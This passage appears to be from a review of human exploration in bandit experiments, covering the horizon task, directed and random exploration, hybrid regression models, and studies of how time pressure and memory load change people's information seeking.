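Here R is the average of the payoffs the player has seen from the option, and α is the information bonus in points. I marks whether the option is the less familiar one, s marks its side of the screen, and B is the player's preference for a side. The probability of choosing option a over option b is

P(a) = 1 / {1 + exp[(R_b − R_a + α(I_b − I_a) + B(s_b − s_a)) / σ_d]}

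where σ_d is the decision noise. The difference I_b − I_a is 1 if b is less familiar, −1 if a is, and 0 if the player has tried both equally often. Geana estimated the bonus, the noise and the side preference for each person separately in each condition.

A single choice percentage isn't enough to identify the bonus. Suppose the less familiar machine has paid 8 points less on average, and players have no preference for either side. A player with a bonus of 4 and a noise of 5 picks this machine 31% of the time, as does a player with no bonus and a noise of 10. When the averages are equal, however, the first player picks the less familiar machine 69% of the time and the second picks it 50% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate both the bonus and the noise by observing choices across many payoff differences.

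The 30 participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left instead of one. With six left, they picked it half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. The information bonus rose with the horizon in 25 of the 30 (t(29) = 5.05, p < 0.0001). Decision noise rose in 28 of the 30 (F(1,119) = 65.97), by about as much with equal information as with unequal information, then fell over the six free choices. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism* later reported the same increases in information seeking and variability with the horizon.

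These results are strong evidence that people take the future into account when they choose. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the games with one free choice provide a baseline for each person's ordinary variability in choice and attitude to ambiguity. Someone who likes unfamiliar machines should pick them in these short games too, so this liking can't explain why the same person picks them more often in long games.

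The baseline also protects against an error in the equation. R is a simple average, but a Bayesian would trust a single payoff less than the average of three. If a machine has paid 30 once, a Bayesian who knows that most machines average about 50 would expect its true average to be above 30. A player who reasons this way could choose the machine more often than the equation predicts, even without wanting information. But this correction is the same with one choice left as with six, so it wouldn't make the estimated bonus larger when six are left.

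The rise in decision noise is harder to interpret. A player with five more choices can correct a bad first one, and may therefore make it less carefully. A resource-rational theory might predict this saving of effort, but the player wouldn't be varying their choices in order to learn. The experiment also doesn't show whether the noise is truly random, which *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* examines.

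### How people compared with the optimal player

Geana also simulated an optimal player and fitted the same equation to its choices. The optimal player's bonus rose with the horizon, as people's did, but people's bonus was larger. People also had a good deal of decision noise, while the optimal player had none.

A simplified calculation gives a sense of how much information should be worth in this game. Suppose the player has no prior expectations about the averages, and will make one choice and then stay with whichever machine looks better for the remaining five. Let d be the number of points by which the familiar machine leads. One more payoff from the unfamiliar machine would move its estimate up or down with a standard deviation of 5.66, compared with 2.31 for one more payoff from the familiar machine. The first choice is evenly balanced when

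d = 5 × [5.66 × g(d/5.66) − 2.31 × g(d/2.31)]

where g(z) = φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)] and φ is the standard normal density. The left side is what the player gives up now by trying the unfamiliar machine, and the right side is the advantage of its information over the five later choices. The two sides are equal at about 3.9 points. A player who could go on exploring after the first choice would have a somewhat different threshold, but people were willing to give up about 8 points.

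The students may have thought payoffs varied more than they did, although they had hundreds of games in which to discover their mistake. The break-even point in this calculation is proportional to the standard deviation of payoffs, so someone who believed the standard deviation was 16 instead of 8 would be right to give up 7.8 points. The extra bonus is also not an obvious remedy for noisy choices, because someone who will choose erratically later usually benefits less from new information.

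People therefore responded to the horizon in the right direction, but they overadjusted in one respect, and their choices were more variable than the optimal player's. This fits the idea that people approximate the optimum, but it doesn't show that they make the best approximation they can, because the experiment didn't measure the mental resources that any strategy requires.

### How uncertainty changes the choice curve

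The other approach keeps the length of the game fixed and varies uncertainty. It relies on the hybrid model, the regression with separate weights for V, RU, and V divided by total uncertainty (TU). Collecting the terms that contain V shows what each kind of uncertainty does:

P(first arm) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU) = Φ[w₂RU + (w₁ + w₃/TU)V]

A graph of this probability against V is an S-shaped choice curve. Its intercept, which is its height where the two arms look equally good, depends on w₂RU, so relative uncertainty shifts the curve to one side. Its slope depends on w₁ + w₃/TU, so total uncertainty changes its steepness.

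A hypothetical player with w₁ = 0.05, w₂ = 0.05 and w₃ = 0.5 chooses between two arms with the same estimated payoff. One arm is untried, with a standard deviation of 10. The player has tried the other once, which leaves a standard deviation of 3.02. The player picks the first arm 64% of the time if it is the untried one (RU = 6.98) and 36% of the time if the second arm is (RU = −6.98). Total uncertainty is 10.44 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the information bonus.

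Now suppose the player has tried both arms equally often, so relative uncertainty is zero, and the first arm's estimate is 3 points higher. After one try of each arm, TU is 4.26 and the player picks the first arm 69% of the time. After ten tries of each, TU is 1.41 and the player picks it 89% of the time. The gap between the estimates is the same, but the player is more certain of them and so chooses more consistently. A player with w₃ = 0 would pick the first arm equally often in both cases.

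A researcher can look for two signatures in the data: the intercept changes when the more uncertain arm switches sides, and the slope changes when both arms become more uncertain. Boltzmann exploration with a fixed temperature would produce neither change.

### Gershman's two bandit experiments

The psychologist Samuel Gershman looked for both signatures in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018). In the first of its two experiments, one arm's payoff varied and the other's was fixed. In the second, both arms' payoffs varied.

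In the first experiment, a player has no uncertainty about the fixed arm after seeing its reward. If the variable arm comes first in the formulas, RU and TU then both equal that arm's standard deviation, so they always change together. The hybrid model can still distinguish their effects, because RU moves the intercept and TU changes the slope, but only if the model's equation is right. In the second experiment, RU and TU can vary separately, because a player can be equally uncertain about both arms, or more uncertain about either, at different levels of total uncertainty.

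The data with two variable arms have become a standard set for testing models of exploration. According to *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019), they come from 44 people who each played 20 games of ten choices, for a total of 8,800 choices. Each arm's average payoff came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100, and individual payoffs varied around it with a variance of 10, as in the two-arm game. The first choice of each game provides no information about the weights, because V and RU are both zero before the player has tried either arm. This leaves 180 useful choices per person.

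Gershman found that people used both directed and random exploration. However, when *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* fitted regression weights to each person separately, Thompson sampling described a large fraction of the participants well, while others tended towards a mixture of strategies. A group average can therefore suggest a mixture that few participants use.

The main weakness of this dataset is that all its choices are free. Players still learn most about the arms they like, so researchers must remove the confound statistically. To do this, they need an estimate and a standard deviation for each arm before every choice, which they usually compute with a Kalman filter, the same Bayesian updating as in the two-arm game. If people forget old payoffs or rely too much on recent ones, the calculated uncertainties will be wrong, and the weights on them may be wrong too.

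The regression also uses one value of w₂ for all ten choices, although information is worth less as the end approaches and nothing on the last choice. A player who explores a lot at first and then stops gets an intermediate weight that describes neither period. People may also adjust their bonus according to overall uncertainty. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people avoid uncertain options when overall uncertainty is high, which would require w₂ to change sign.

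### Arms labelled risky or safe

In *Uncertainty and exploration*, Gershman separated relative from total uncertainty by labelling each arm "safe" or "risky". Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) used the same design and describe it in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*. The player sees the labels before each choice. Within a block of choices, a safe arm always pays the same amount, while a risky arm's payoffs vary around a fixed average. The player knows these rules but not the amounts, which change from block to block.

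There are four possible pairs of labels. With the same variances as in the two-arm game, a player who has tried each arm once would be in one of these positions:

| First arm | Second arm | Relative uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Safe | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Safe | Risky | −3.02 | 3.02 |
| Risky | Risky | 0 | 4.26 |
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first two rows tests for directed exploration. The more uncertain arm changes sides while total uncertainty stays the same, so an information bonus should shift the intercept but not the slope. Comparing the last two rows tests for random exploration, because total uncertainty changes while the two arms in each row are equally uncertain. Someone who follows Thompson sampling should choose less consistently between two risky arms than between two safe ones. With two safe arms, they would always choose the better one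 after trying each once, so any later mistakes must come from noise unrelated to uncertainty about payoffs.

The labeled games improve on ordinary ones because the experimenter decides which arm is harder to learn about. Players still choose how often to try each arm, so their preferences still affect their uncertainty but no longer determine it alone. Gershman concluded from people's choices that different computations of uncertainty control directed and random exploration independently.

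Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 people as they did the task. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked relative uncertainty, while activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, farther back, tracked total uncertainty. These correlations are further evidence of separate computations, but they don't show that either region is necessary for the behavior.

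The labels introduce a new confound, because a risky arm is harder to learn about and also has more variable payoffs. Someone who enjoys gambling might prefer it even after learning its average payoff exactly, and this taste could look like directed exploration in the regression. Conversely, a dislike of gambling could mask a real information bonus.

### A larger test with stable and fluctuating arms

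*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) addressed this problem by changing the source of the uncertainty. It labelled each arm "stable" or "fluctuating". Individual payoffs were equally variable on both, but a stable arm's average stayed the same throughout a block of ten choices, while a fluctuating arm's average took a random step each round.

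The player's knowledge of a fluctuating arm therefore goes out of date. Suppose individual payoffs have a variance of 10 and each step adds 4 to the variance of the player's belief about the arm's average payoff. Even if the player pulls the arm every time, the standard deviation of that belief settles at about 2.9 before each pull. After ten pulls of a stable arm, it would be only 1.0. A player with an information bonus should thus favour a fluctuating arm over a stable one when their estimated averages are equal.

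The 501 participants in the first experiment made about 150,000 choices in total and chose the better arm about 80% of the time. When only one of the two arms fluctuated, the intercept depended on which one (p = 0.013), as directed exploration predicts. The intercept did not differ between pairs of fluctuating arms and pairs of stable arms, which should have about the same relative uncertainty.

The shift was small, with fitted intercepts of −0.045 when only the right arm fluctuated and 0.016 when only the left one did. These correspond to choosing the left arm 48.2% and 50.6% of the time when the two arms looked equally good. An effect of about two percentage points is easy to detect in 150,000 choices but would be very hard to see in one person's play. It is an average over whole blocks, however, and the bonus may be larger when the arms differ more in uncertainty.

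The slope differed much more clearly between two fluctuating arms and two stable ones (p < 0.001), and when only one arm fluctuated, the slope did not depend significantly on which one it was. Fan and colleagues interpret the difference as more random choice under greater total uncertainty. Confusingly, they call the curve for two fluctuating arms "steeper", which would ordinarily mean less random choice. The regression on all the choices supports their interpretation. The weight on V/TU was positive (1.06), so people responded less to a given value difference when total uncertainty was higher.

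The weights on V (1.58) and RU (0.14, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18) were also positive. The full hybrid model fitted better than versions with only one exploration strategy. To check the method, Fan and colleagues simulated players with known weights and recovered those weights almost perfectly from their choices. The simulated players learned in the way the model assumes, so the regression can separate the strategies if people learn that way too.

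A second experiment with 484 people had similar results. The intercept shifted by 0.062, almost exactly as much as in the first experiment, and the slope again differed between two fluctuating arms and two stable ones. Participants also predicted the payoffs at the end of each block and rated their confidence, so the researchers could measure uncertainty without inferring it from choices.

These ratings were useful for interpreting differences between people. In the first experiment, participants who reported more bodily symptoms of anxiety, such as sweating and trembling, put less weight on relative uncertainty. The evidence was modest (p = 0.034), and this association was one of several tested across four aspects of anxiety. In the second experiment, people with more of these symptoms also underestimated relative uncertainty, which may explain the lower weight. A low w₂ may therefore mean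 that someone underestimates how much less they know about one arm, rather than that they place little value on information.

Fan and colleagues thus made it less likely that a taste for variable payoffs explains the preference for uncertain arms. But a player might like a fluctuating arm simply because it is unpredictable, and would then keep choosing it on the last round, when learning about it can no longer bring reward. The effects were still present when the researchers analysed only the fourth to tenth choices of each block, but these could reflect either a lasting taste for uncertainty or a wish to learn for the few choices that remain. The horizon task separates these explanations better because it compares the same person's first free choice when information can still be useful and when it can't.

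## Choice experiments that complicate the two-strategy account

In the horizon task, people choose more variably when more choices remain, and psychologists call this random exploration. But decision noise in the fitted equation includes every influence that the equation leaves out. Suppose a player judges each slot machine by its highest payoff so far instead of its average. The equation would treat many of this player's choices as noise, even though the player would always choose the same way given the same payoffs.

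### Presenting the same choice twice

Siyu Wang and Robert Wilson looked for such hidden regularities in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026). They analysed the choices of 65 students after excluding 15 who did no better than chance at the end of long games. On average, each student played about 65 pairs of games in which the four dictated choices and their payoffs were identical. Several minutes separated the two games in a pair so that the students wouldn't notice the repetition.

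If a choice depends only on the payoffs shown, it should be the same both times. If the variability is independent from one game to the next, the chance of a mismatch depends on p, the probability of choosing the machine with the lower average:

P(different choices) = 2p(1 − p)

A player with p = 20% should therefore choose differently in 32% of pairs. Wang and Wilson calculated this prediction separately for each payoff difference and each balance of information, because pooling the conditions would make the predicted rate too high. For example, a player might never pick the lower machine when the payoff difference is large, but pick it 40% of the time when the difference is small. If half the pairs are of each kind, p is still 20% overall, but independent variability would produce different choices in only 24% of pairs.

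The students' mismatch rate was above zero but below the prediction for independent variability, whatever the horizon and the balance of information. Mismatches were also more common with six choices left than with one, so at least part of the extra variability isn't a fixed response to the payoffs.

Wang and Wilson split decision noise into a component that stays the same when a game is repeated and one that changes. The repeatable component accounted for 14.25% of the variance (95% interval 4.9% to 28.8%). They therefore estimate that the stimulus drives at least 14% of the variability and that at most 86% is random.

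The second figure is a maximum because the changing component can include regular influences from outside the game, such as where a player looks or what happened in the previous game. In simulations, the method also recovered only 68% of the true standard deviation of repeatable noise. A rough correction would raise the stimulus-driven share to about a quarter. But the interval reaches well below 14%, so even the minimum is uncertain.

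Both components grew with the horizon, by about the same factor. Wang and Wilson suggest that people may simply give payoffs less weight in long games. Call this weight β and ignore any preference for one side of the screen. A player then picks the first machine when

βΔR + αΔI + noise > 0

where ΔR is the difference in average payoff, ΔI the difference in how informative the machines are, and α the value of information. Dividing by β gives the same rule in the form that researchers fit:

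ΔR + (α/β)ΔI + noise/β > 0

Halving β, the weight on payoffs, doubles the fitted information bonus and both kinds of noise in the fitted model. A player with a bonus of 4 and a noise of 5 would appear to have a bonus of 8 and a noise of 10. A single change in β could therefore increase both measures that researchers interpret as separate strategies. It couldn't explain why someone avoids unfamiliar machines in short games but prefers them in long ones, because changing β doesn't change the sign of the bonus.

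The repeated-choice result mainly shows that decision noise isn't a measure of randomness. It is weaker evidence against random exploration, because a predictable quirk can also lead a player to try a machine they would otherwise neglect, and both predictable and random variability grew when information was more useful. The experiment doesn't test resource rationality, since it doesn't show how much effort either kind of variability saves.

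### Errors that arise during learning

Some of the variability may arise before the player compares the options. In the two-arm game, a player who receives 8 from the first arm should raise that arm's estimate from 0 to 7.27. An imprecise learner might arrive at 5 or 9 instead, then choose whichever arm has the higher estimate. This player is exploiting, but an observer who uses the exact estimates may think the player is exploring. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) builds on evidence that such learning noise causes a substantial share of the variability in people's decisions. By one earlier estimate, it causes most of the choices that look exploratory.

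Their model separates the two sources. After each payoff, the player updates the chosen arm:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (payoff − old estimate) + error

Here k is the learning rate, and the standard deviation of the error is a fixed fraction of the size of the update. The player then chooses by Boltzmann exploration, whose temperature measures variability in choice. An error in learning also affects later choices, because the player carries the wrong estimate forward. The two sources of variability therefore affect switching differently. People with higher temperatures switched arms much more often (rank correlation 0.71), while people with more learning noise switched slightly less often (−0.14).

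Lee and colleagues tested 154 people and repeated the experiment with another 142. In one condition, the arms' average payoffs stayed fixed but individual payoffs were especially variable. In another, the averages drifted. When the averages drifted, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. Simulations suggest that both adjustments are sensible, because learning errors reduce payoffs more when averages drift, while variable choices reduce them less. In both conditions, people lost about 12% of their possible advantage over random choice to learning noise and about 4% to choice variability.

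These findings weaken the evidence for random exploration, since researchers who fit a model without learning noise can mistake calculation errors for an exploration strategy. They don't eliminate that evidence, because Lee and colleagues needed both sources of variability to fit people's choices. Researchers may misinterpret results from the horizon task in the same way if players average the first four payoffs less carefully in long games.

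Learning noise is compatible with resource rationality, but the steady losses of 12% and 4% aren't strong evidence for it. Someone who weighed effort against reward would stop refining an estimate once more precision wasn't worth the effort, which wouldn't usually produce the same percentage loss in both conditions. Lee and colleagues didn't measure effort, and they acknowledge that people may be optimising a different trade-off.

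### People who avoid uncertainty

A group average can hide large differences between people. If half of a group prefers uncertain arms and the other half avoids them equally strongly, the average information bonus is zero.

Paunov and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, found differences of this kind among 56 adults who played a two-armed game on two days. Each arm's average payoff switched without warning between 30, 50 and 70 points. The researchers alternated four dictated choices with eight free ones to weaken the usual link between reward and uncertainty. Payoffs always varied equally on both arms, so a taste for gambling can't explain a preference for the less certain arm.

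On average, people slightly avoided the more uncertain arm (p = 0.01), but individuals ranged from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it. Their weights on relative uncertainty correlated at 0.49 between the two days, while their weights on total uncertainty correlated at only 0.20, which was not statistically significant. A reviewer for the journal eLife therefore objected that the paper overstated the stability of these measures, and another called the sample small. A third pointed out that the dictated choices separate reward from uncertainty only for the first few free choices afterward.

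People also tended to repeat their previous choice and to follow a win-stay-lose-shift rule, staying with an arm after a better payoff than expected and leaving it after a worse one. The full model gave people's actual choices an average probability of 71.8%. Leaving out expected reward lowered this by 7.3 percentage points, leaving out repetition by 5.7, and leaving out relative uncertainty by only 0.11.

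Ignoring these habits can distort estimates of directed exploration. A player who leaves an arm after a disappointing payoff often moves to one they know less about, which looks like seeking uncertainty, while a player who keeps repeating a choice stays with the arm they know best, which looks like avoiding it. Paunov and colleagues found that leaving out the habits inflated the apparent effect of relative uncertainty. The repetition habit may be partly an artefact, because someone who has overestimated an arm through learning noise will keep choosing it in the belief that it pays more.

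Greater total uncertainty made people rely more on both habits, but it didn't reliably weaken the influence of expected reward. It should have if people choose more randomly when they know less. The game therefore provided little group-level support for either strategy, which counts against the claim that people generally combine the two. The evidence against random exploration is weaker than the evidence on individual differences, because a sample of 56 could easily miss a small effect.

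A resource-rational account could explain both the habits and the differences between people. Repeating a choice takes little thought, avoiding uncertainty may save effort, and people with different capacities should explore differently. But the study measured neither effort nor capacity, so it can't test that account.

### Novelty seeking and blind choice

People might also explore without calculating uncertainty at all. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, tested two such shortcuts. Novelty seeking adds a fixed bonus to any option the player has never seen pay out, and nothing to the others. Value-free random exploration ignores everything the player knows on a fraction ε of choices. With three options,

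P(option) = (1 − ε) × P(option under the main strategy) + ε/3

If ε is 0.15, the player picks even a hopeless option at least 5% of the time.

On each trial, players chose among three of four kinds of apple tree, and larger apples were worth more. The first kind came with three apples that players could see before choosing, the second with one, and the third with none. The fourth also came with one, but its trees were generally much poorer. Players got either one pick or six, depending on the trial. The researchers presented every trial twice, because blind choice should make people less consistent as well as lead them to pick poor trees.

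The 59 people analysed were more likely to pick both the new tree (p = 0.022) and the poor tree (p = 0.049) first when the horizon was longer. The second result is borderline, and the fitted ε didn't rise significantly with the horizon on average (p = 0.17), so some picks of the poor tree could be lapses of attention. Dubois and colleagues argue against this, partly because response times for these picks were no different. They also found that people who had taken propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, picked the poor tree less often and chose more consistently. This suggests that a distinct process underlies blind choice, but it doesn't show that people use that process to learn.

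Without shortcuts in the models, a mixture of UCB and Thompson sampling predicted choices better than either alone, as in Gershman's work. Once the researchers added two shortcuts, novelty seeking and blind choice, the mixture lost this advantage, and Thompson sampling with both shortcuts did best. The three best models all contained the shortcuts but differed in the more complex strategy paired with them.

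The experiment therefore casts doubt on the particular pair of algorithms in the hybrid model, but not on the broader division between directed and random exploration, because novelty seeking is directed and blind choice is random. With three options, Thompson sampling can also favour an untried one, so a model without UCB can still produce some preference for the unknown. A bonus for completely new options can't explain behaviour in the horizon task, where players have tried both machines before their first free choice.

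Shortcuts save effort, and so support resource rationality, only if they replace harder calculations. In the best model, people track an average and an uncertainty for every tree, then add a novelty bonus. Choosing blindly spares them these calculations only occasionally. A longer horizon also increased novelty seeking more in people with higher IQs, which would be surprising if novelty seeking were mainly a substitute for harder calculations in people with less capacity.

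### Whether the measures capture a lasting trait

If these experiments measure how a person explores, they should rank people similarly on another day and in another task. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave 175 people three bandit tasks twice, six weeks apart. The tasks were the horizon task, a two-armed task like Fan and colleagues' but without labels on the arms, and a four-armed restless bandit.

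Retest reliability was measured with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative positions and near 0 if their first results don't predict their second. In the horizon task, each measure was the change in a weight between short and long games.

| Task | Reliability of the weight on estimated value | Reliability of the weight on uncertainty or information |
|---|---|---|
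| Horizon task | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Two-armed game | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Restless bandit | 0.47 | 0.51 |

A simple count of how often people switched arms was more reliable, at 0.56 to 0.69, and most of the questionnaires and memory tests had reliabilities above 0.75. Agreement between tasks was also weak. Measures of directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed game and the restless bandit, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between those games and the horizon task.

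Subtraction is one reason for the horizon task's poor results. If a measure has reliability r in both short and long games, varies equally between people in each, and correlates at c between them, then

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the difference has a reliability of only 0.4. Comparing short and long games makes the experiment convincing, but it also removes much of the variation between people.

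A measure can be unreliable even when the effect is real. If everyone's information bonus rose by exactly 5 points, the rise would be easy to detect but couldn't be used to rank people. In Witte and colleagues' data, a longer horizon increased the weight on information in both sessions, but its effect on the weight on value, which reflects random exploration, appeared only in the first. The second session therefore did not replicate part of the two-strategy account, though their version of the task had half as many games as usual and hid past payoffs, so players had to remember them.

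Witte and colleagues then tried to improve the measures by using only the long games of the horizon task and removing the term for Thompson sampling from the two-armed model, because it overlapped heavily with the weight on value. Combining the three tasks now produced a factor for the weight on value that was stable over six weeks, with a correlation of 0.78. But using only long games gives up the baseline that short games provide. The factor may also partly measure how accurately people play, since a high weight on value means consistently picking the better-looking arm, and the factor correlated with working memory at 0.37. A factor for directed exploration was harder to establish and depended mostly on the restless bandit.

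Neither factor was significantly related to self-reported curiosity, openness, mood, or symptoms of anxiety and depression. This is a reason not to use these tasks to assess personality or mental health, but weak links could still exist. A study of 200 people would detect a true correlation of 0.1 less than a third of the time, and Fan and colleagues found their link with anxiety in a much larger sample. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, Dubois and Hauser (2022) reported that impulsivity was associated with blind choice in large online samples. Witte and colleagues measured neither impulsivity nor blind choice, so the two results don't conflict.

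Participants' behavior in the restless bandit is a more serious problem for the two-strategy account. People avoided uncertain arms in both sessions, although simulations showed that seeking them would have earned more. In the two-armed game, people preferred uncertain arms at first but avoided them after five choices. The fitted models had no term for repetition, so a habit of staying with the same arm might explain some of the avoidance.

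Avoiding uncertainty in the restless bandit wasn't optimal but could still have been resource-rational. Witte and colleagues note that the best strategy in such experiments usually earns only a few cents more than a simple one, which may not be worth the extra thought. In their version of the horizon task, exploring had no benefit, because trying the less familiar machine once never changed which machine looked better.

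## Experiments that vary or measure mental load

If people avoid uncertain options partly because exploring takes effort, they should explore differently when they have less effort to spare. Researchers can test this by rushing people or giving them something else to remember, then comparing their choices with and without the burden. This is the most direct test of the resource-rational hypothesis because the experimenter changes the resource instead of inferring it from the choices that the resource is supposed to explain.

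### What a shortage should change

Directed exploration should decrease when time or memory runs short, because it requires players to keep track of their uncertainty as well as past payoffs. The extra reward it brings may no longer justify the effort.

Saving effort by imagining fewer futures should increase random exploration, while saving effort on learning should reduce it.

A load might also simply make people worse at the task. Suppose a player in the two-arm game chooses according to

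P(first arm) = Φ(0.1V + 0.15RU)

so that one point of standard deviation is worth 1.5 points of estimated payoff. After one pull of the first arm, with V at 7.27 and RU at −6.98, this player picks the untried arm 63% of the time. If load doubles the noise in the player's choices, both weights halve and the figure falls to 56%. If load instead halves only the weight on uncertainty, the figure falls to 42%. General noise can weaken a preference for the untried arm, but it can't turn it into a preference for the familiar one. It also doesn't change how many points the player would give up for information.

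A smaller information bonus under load therefore can't be explained by general noise alone. It could mean that the player stopped exploring because it was no longer worth the effort, or that they lost track of which arm was less familiar.

### Less time to choose

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, predicted that people under time pressure would do less directed exploration and choose more randomly. Earlier studies had found both more and less exploration under such burdens. Ninety-nine people recruited online each played 40 rounds of 20 choices between four arms. They had unlimited time in some rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in others, where they earned nothing if they missed the deadline.

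The researchers gave each arm a score:

score = α × (estimated payoff + β × standard deviation) + γ × (1 if the player chose this arm last time, otherwise 0)

Arms with higher scores were more likely choices, as in Boltzmann exploration. The fitted weights changed as follows:

| | Unlimited time | 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Response to value (α) | 9.21 | 7.31 |
| Information bonus per point of standard deviation (β) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
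| Tendency to repeat (γ) | 1.58 | 1.91 |

General noise would have reduced α and γ by the same proportion and left β unchanged. α fell by about a fifth, so general noise would have lowered γ to about 1.25, but γ rose. Directed exploration fell as predicted. The information bonus dropped by more than a third. With unlimited time, people briefly tried less familiar arms more often around the third choice of a round, and this increase almost disappeared under time pressure.

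The results gave less support to the prediction about random exploration. Under time pressure, people's choices depended less on value, which Wu and colleagues count as more random exploration. But the choices also became less varied, and repeating a choice that paid poorly is hardly exploration. The odds of repeating the previous choice were 1.4 times as high, and repetition depended less on whether that choice had paid well.

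Players may have repeated choices simply because they had little time to find a new key in 400 milliseconds and could prepare to press the old one in advance. Among rushed players, those with larger information bonuses also earned more, which suggests that exploring less lost points. Repetition could still have been sensible if exploring took enough effort, but the experiment didn't measure that effort. Wu and colleagues add that time pressure may have changed how people learned from payoffs, although they assumed in their model that it didn't.

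### Less memory to spare

In *Should we control?*, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and Alexander (2019) loaded participants' memory instead. They were testing a popular view that people exploit by default and need self-control to explore. On this view, load should increase exploitation and reduce every kind of exploration.

Twenty-five students played 128 games on each of two days, choosing between three decks of cards. The computer dictated the first six choices in each game. In half the games it drew twice from every deck, and in the other half it drew four times from one deck, twice from another and never from the third. Before the free choices began, the students saw nine digits to memorise. After each free choice they saw one of the digits and had to report the one that followed it. On one day the digits were in random order, and on the other they ran from 1 to 9. The random order did increase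 mental load, since students got 49% of the digits right, compared with 99% in the easy version, and took about twice as long to choose a deck.

The first free choice after unequal sampling changed like this:

| Choice | Easy digits | Hard digits |
|---|---|---|
| Untried deck (directed exploration) | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Better-looking of the two tried decks (exploitation) | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| Worse-looking of the two tried decks (random exploration) | 13.0% | 20.2% |

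Occasional guessing can't produce this pattern. Students would have had to guess on about 97% of games to bring choices of the untried deck down to 33.8%, and they would then have chosen all three decks about equally often. Instead, they picked the better-looking deck more often than before. When students had seen all the decks equally often, load made them pick the best-looking deck less often (63% of the time with hard digits and 73% with easy ones), so exploitation is not an effortless default.

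In the researchers' model, a lower weight on information explained the first result, with no change in choice noise, but the model couldn't reproduce the second result. Adding a separate weight on reward let it reproduce both, yet none of the fitted parameters differed reliably between the two days. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues suspected that they had too few choices to estimate the parameters. More choices wouldn't have helped, because the model multiplies the weighted reward and the weighted information by a third number that sets the randomness. Doubling that number and halving both weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model can't distinguish a weaker response to both reward and information from an increase in noise.

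The students may also have forgotten which deck was new, since past payoffs didn't stay on the screen and the digits appeared just before the first free choice. A student who had lost track of the untried deck would look like one who no longer cared about information. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell random exploration from a general increase in noise because they didn't vary the horizon.

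In *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*, Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022) had 95 students choose between slices of a pie, each with a fixed chance of reward, between 35% and 65%. They varied mental load by giving the pie four or eight slices and by either leaving past outcomes visible or hiding them. After a few assigned choices, students made 30 free ones.

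With four slices and visible outcomes, the fitted bonus for uncertainty was 2.48. Doubling the number of slices lowered it by 3.92, and hiding past outcomes lowered it by 2.80, so either change alone was enough to remove it. The evidence for the effect of hiding outcomes was weaker, with a 95.5% posterior probability of a decrease, just short of the researchers' 97.5% standard. They analysed only the first free choice of each game, which gave eight choices per student.

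Brown and colleagues argue that these students were adjusting to the burden, not failing under it. Overwhelmed players should choose more randomly, but these students tended to choose slices with a perfect record more often. With eight slices, their choices also became, if anything, more sensitive to value. With hidden outcomes, their choices became somewhat noisier, which the researchers interpret as a mixture of adjustment and impairment.

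Their simulations complicate the result for larger pies, because with four or eight slices a simulated player earned more the less it explored, at least among rules that apply the same bonus to all 30 choices. Exploring less therefore moved students towards a higher score, but it would also have helped a player with unlimited memory who used one of these rules. Hiding outcomes is a better test, because it makes no difference to someone who remembers everything. People who expect to forget a slice's outcome gain less by trying it, so exploring less could be sensible for them. Brown and colleagues call the change "resource-rational-like" and say that future work should derive an actual resource-rational model for the task.

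### Loads with smaller or different effects

The results of the newest of these experiments are less consistent. In *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, Singh, Dutt and Rao (2026) tested 60 adults, half of whom answered a trivia question before each of 50 decisions. Participants chose between about 3 points for certain and a 20% chance of about 17 points. They could first give up 1 point to learn the exact chance of winning.

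Answering trivia slowed decisions from 3.3 to 4.4 seconds and reduced risky choices from 51% to 43%. It had no overall effect on how often people paid for information (p = 0.92), but the effect differed between the half of participants who had received electrical brain stimulation and the half who had received a sham version. In the sham group, people who answered trivia bought information 22% of the time, compared with 30% for those who didn't. In the stimulation group, those who answered trivia bought it more often than those who didn't.

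The sham group's result fits the prediction, but it comes from only about 30 people, and buying less information was also the better policy. The chance of winning was always between 18% and 22%, so knowing it exactly was worth at most about a third of a point, but participants had to spend a full point to learn it. They also finished each trivia question before the decision appeared, so the trivia was more an interruption than a mental load during the choice.

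Li, Chen and Collins (2025), in *Humans integrate heuristics and Bayesian inference to efficiently explore under uncertainty*, found almost no effect of load. Participants had to discover which of six animals was hiding a bee, and the answer changed without warning. In the harder version, they also had to count pumpkins to work out which key to press. Accuracy in the first three attempts after a change didn't differ significantly between versions (p = 0.11 and p = 0.24 for two kinds of change). However, the researchers excluded people who still performed poorly after time to learn, 6 of 56 in the easier version and 12 of 56 in the harder one, which may have removed those whom the load affected most. Counting pumpkins also made it harder to enter a choice, more than it made it harder to search for the bee.

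In both versions, full Bayesian inference described people less well than a model that explores until one animal seems likely enough and then stops tracking the others. This supports the idea that people save mental effort, but it doesn't show that they save more of it under load.

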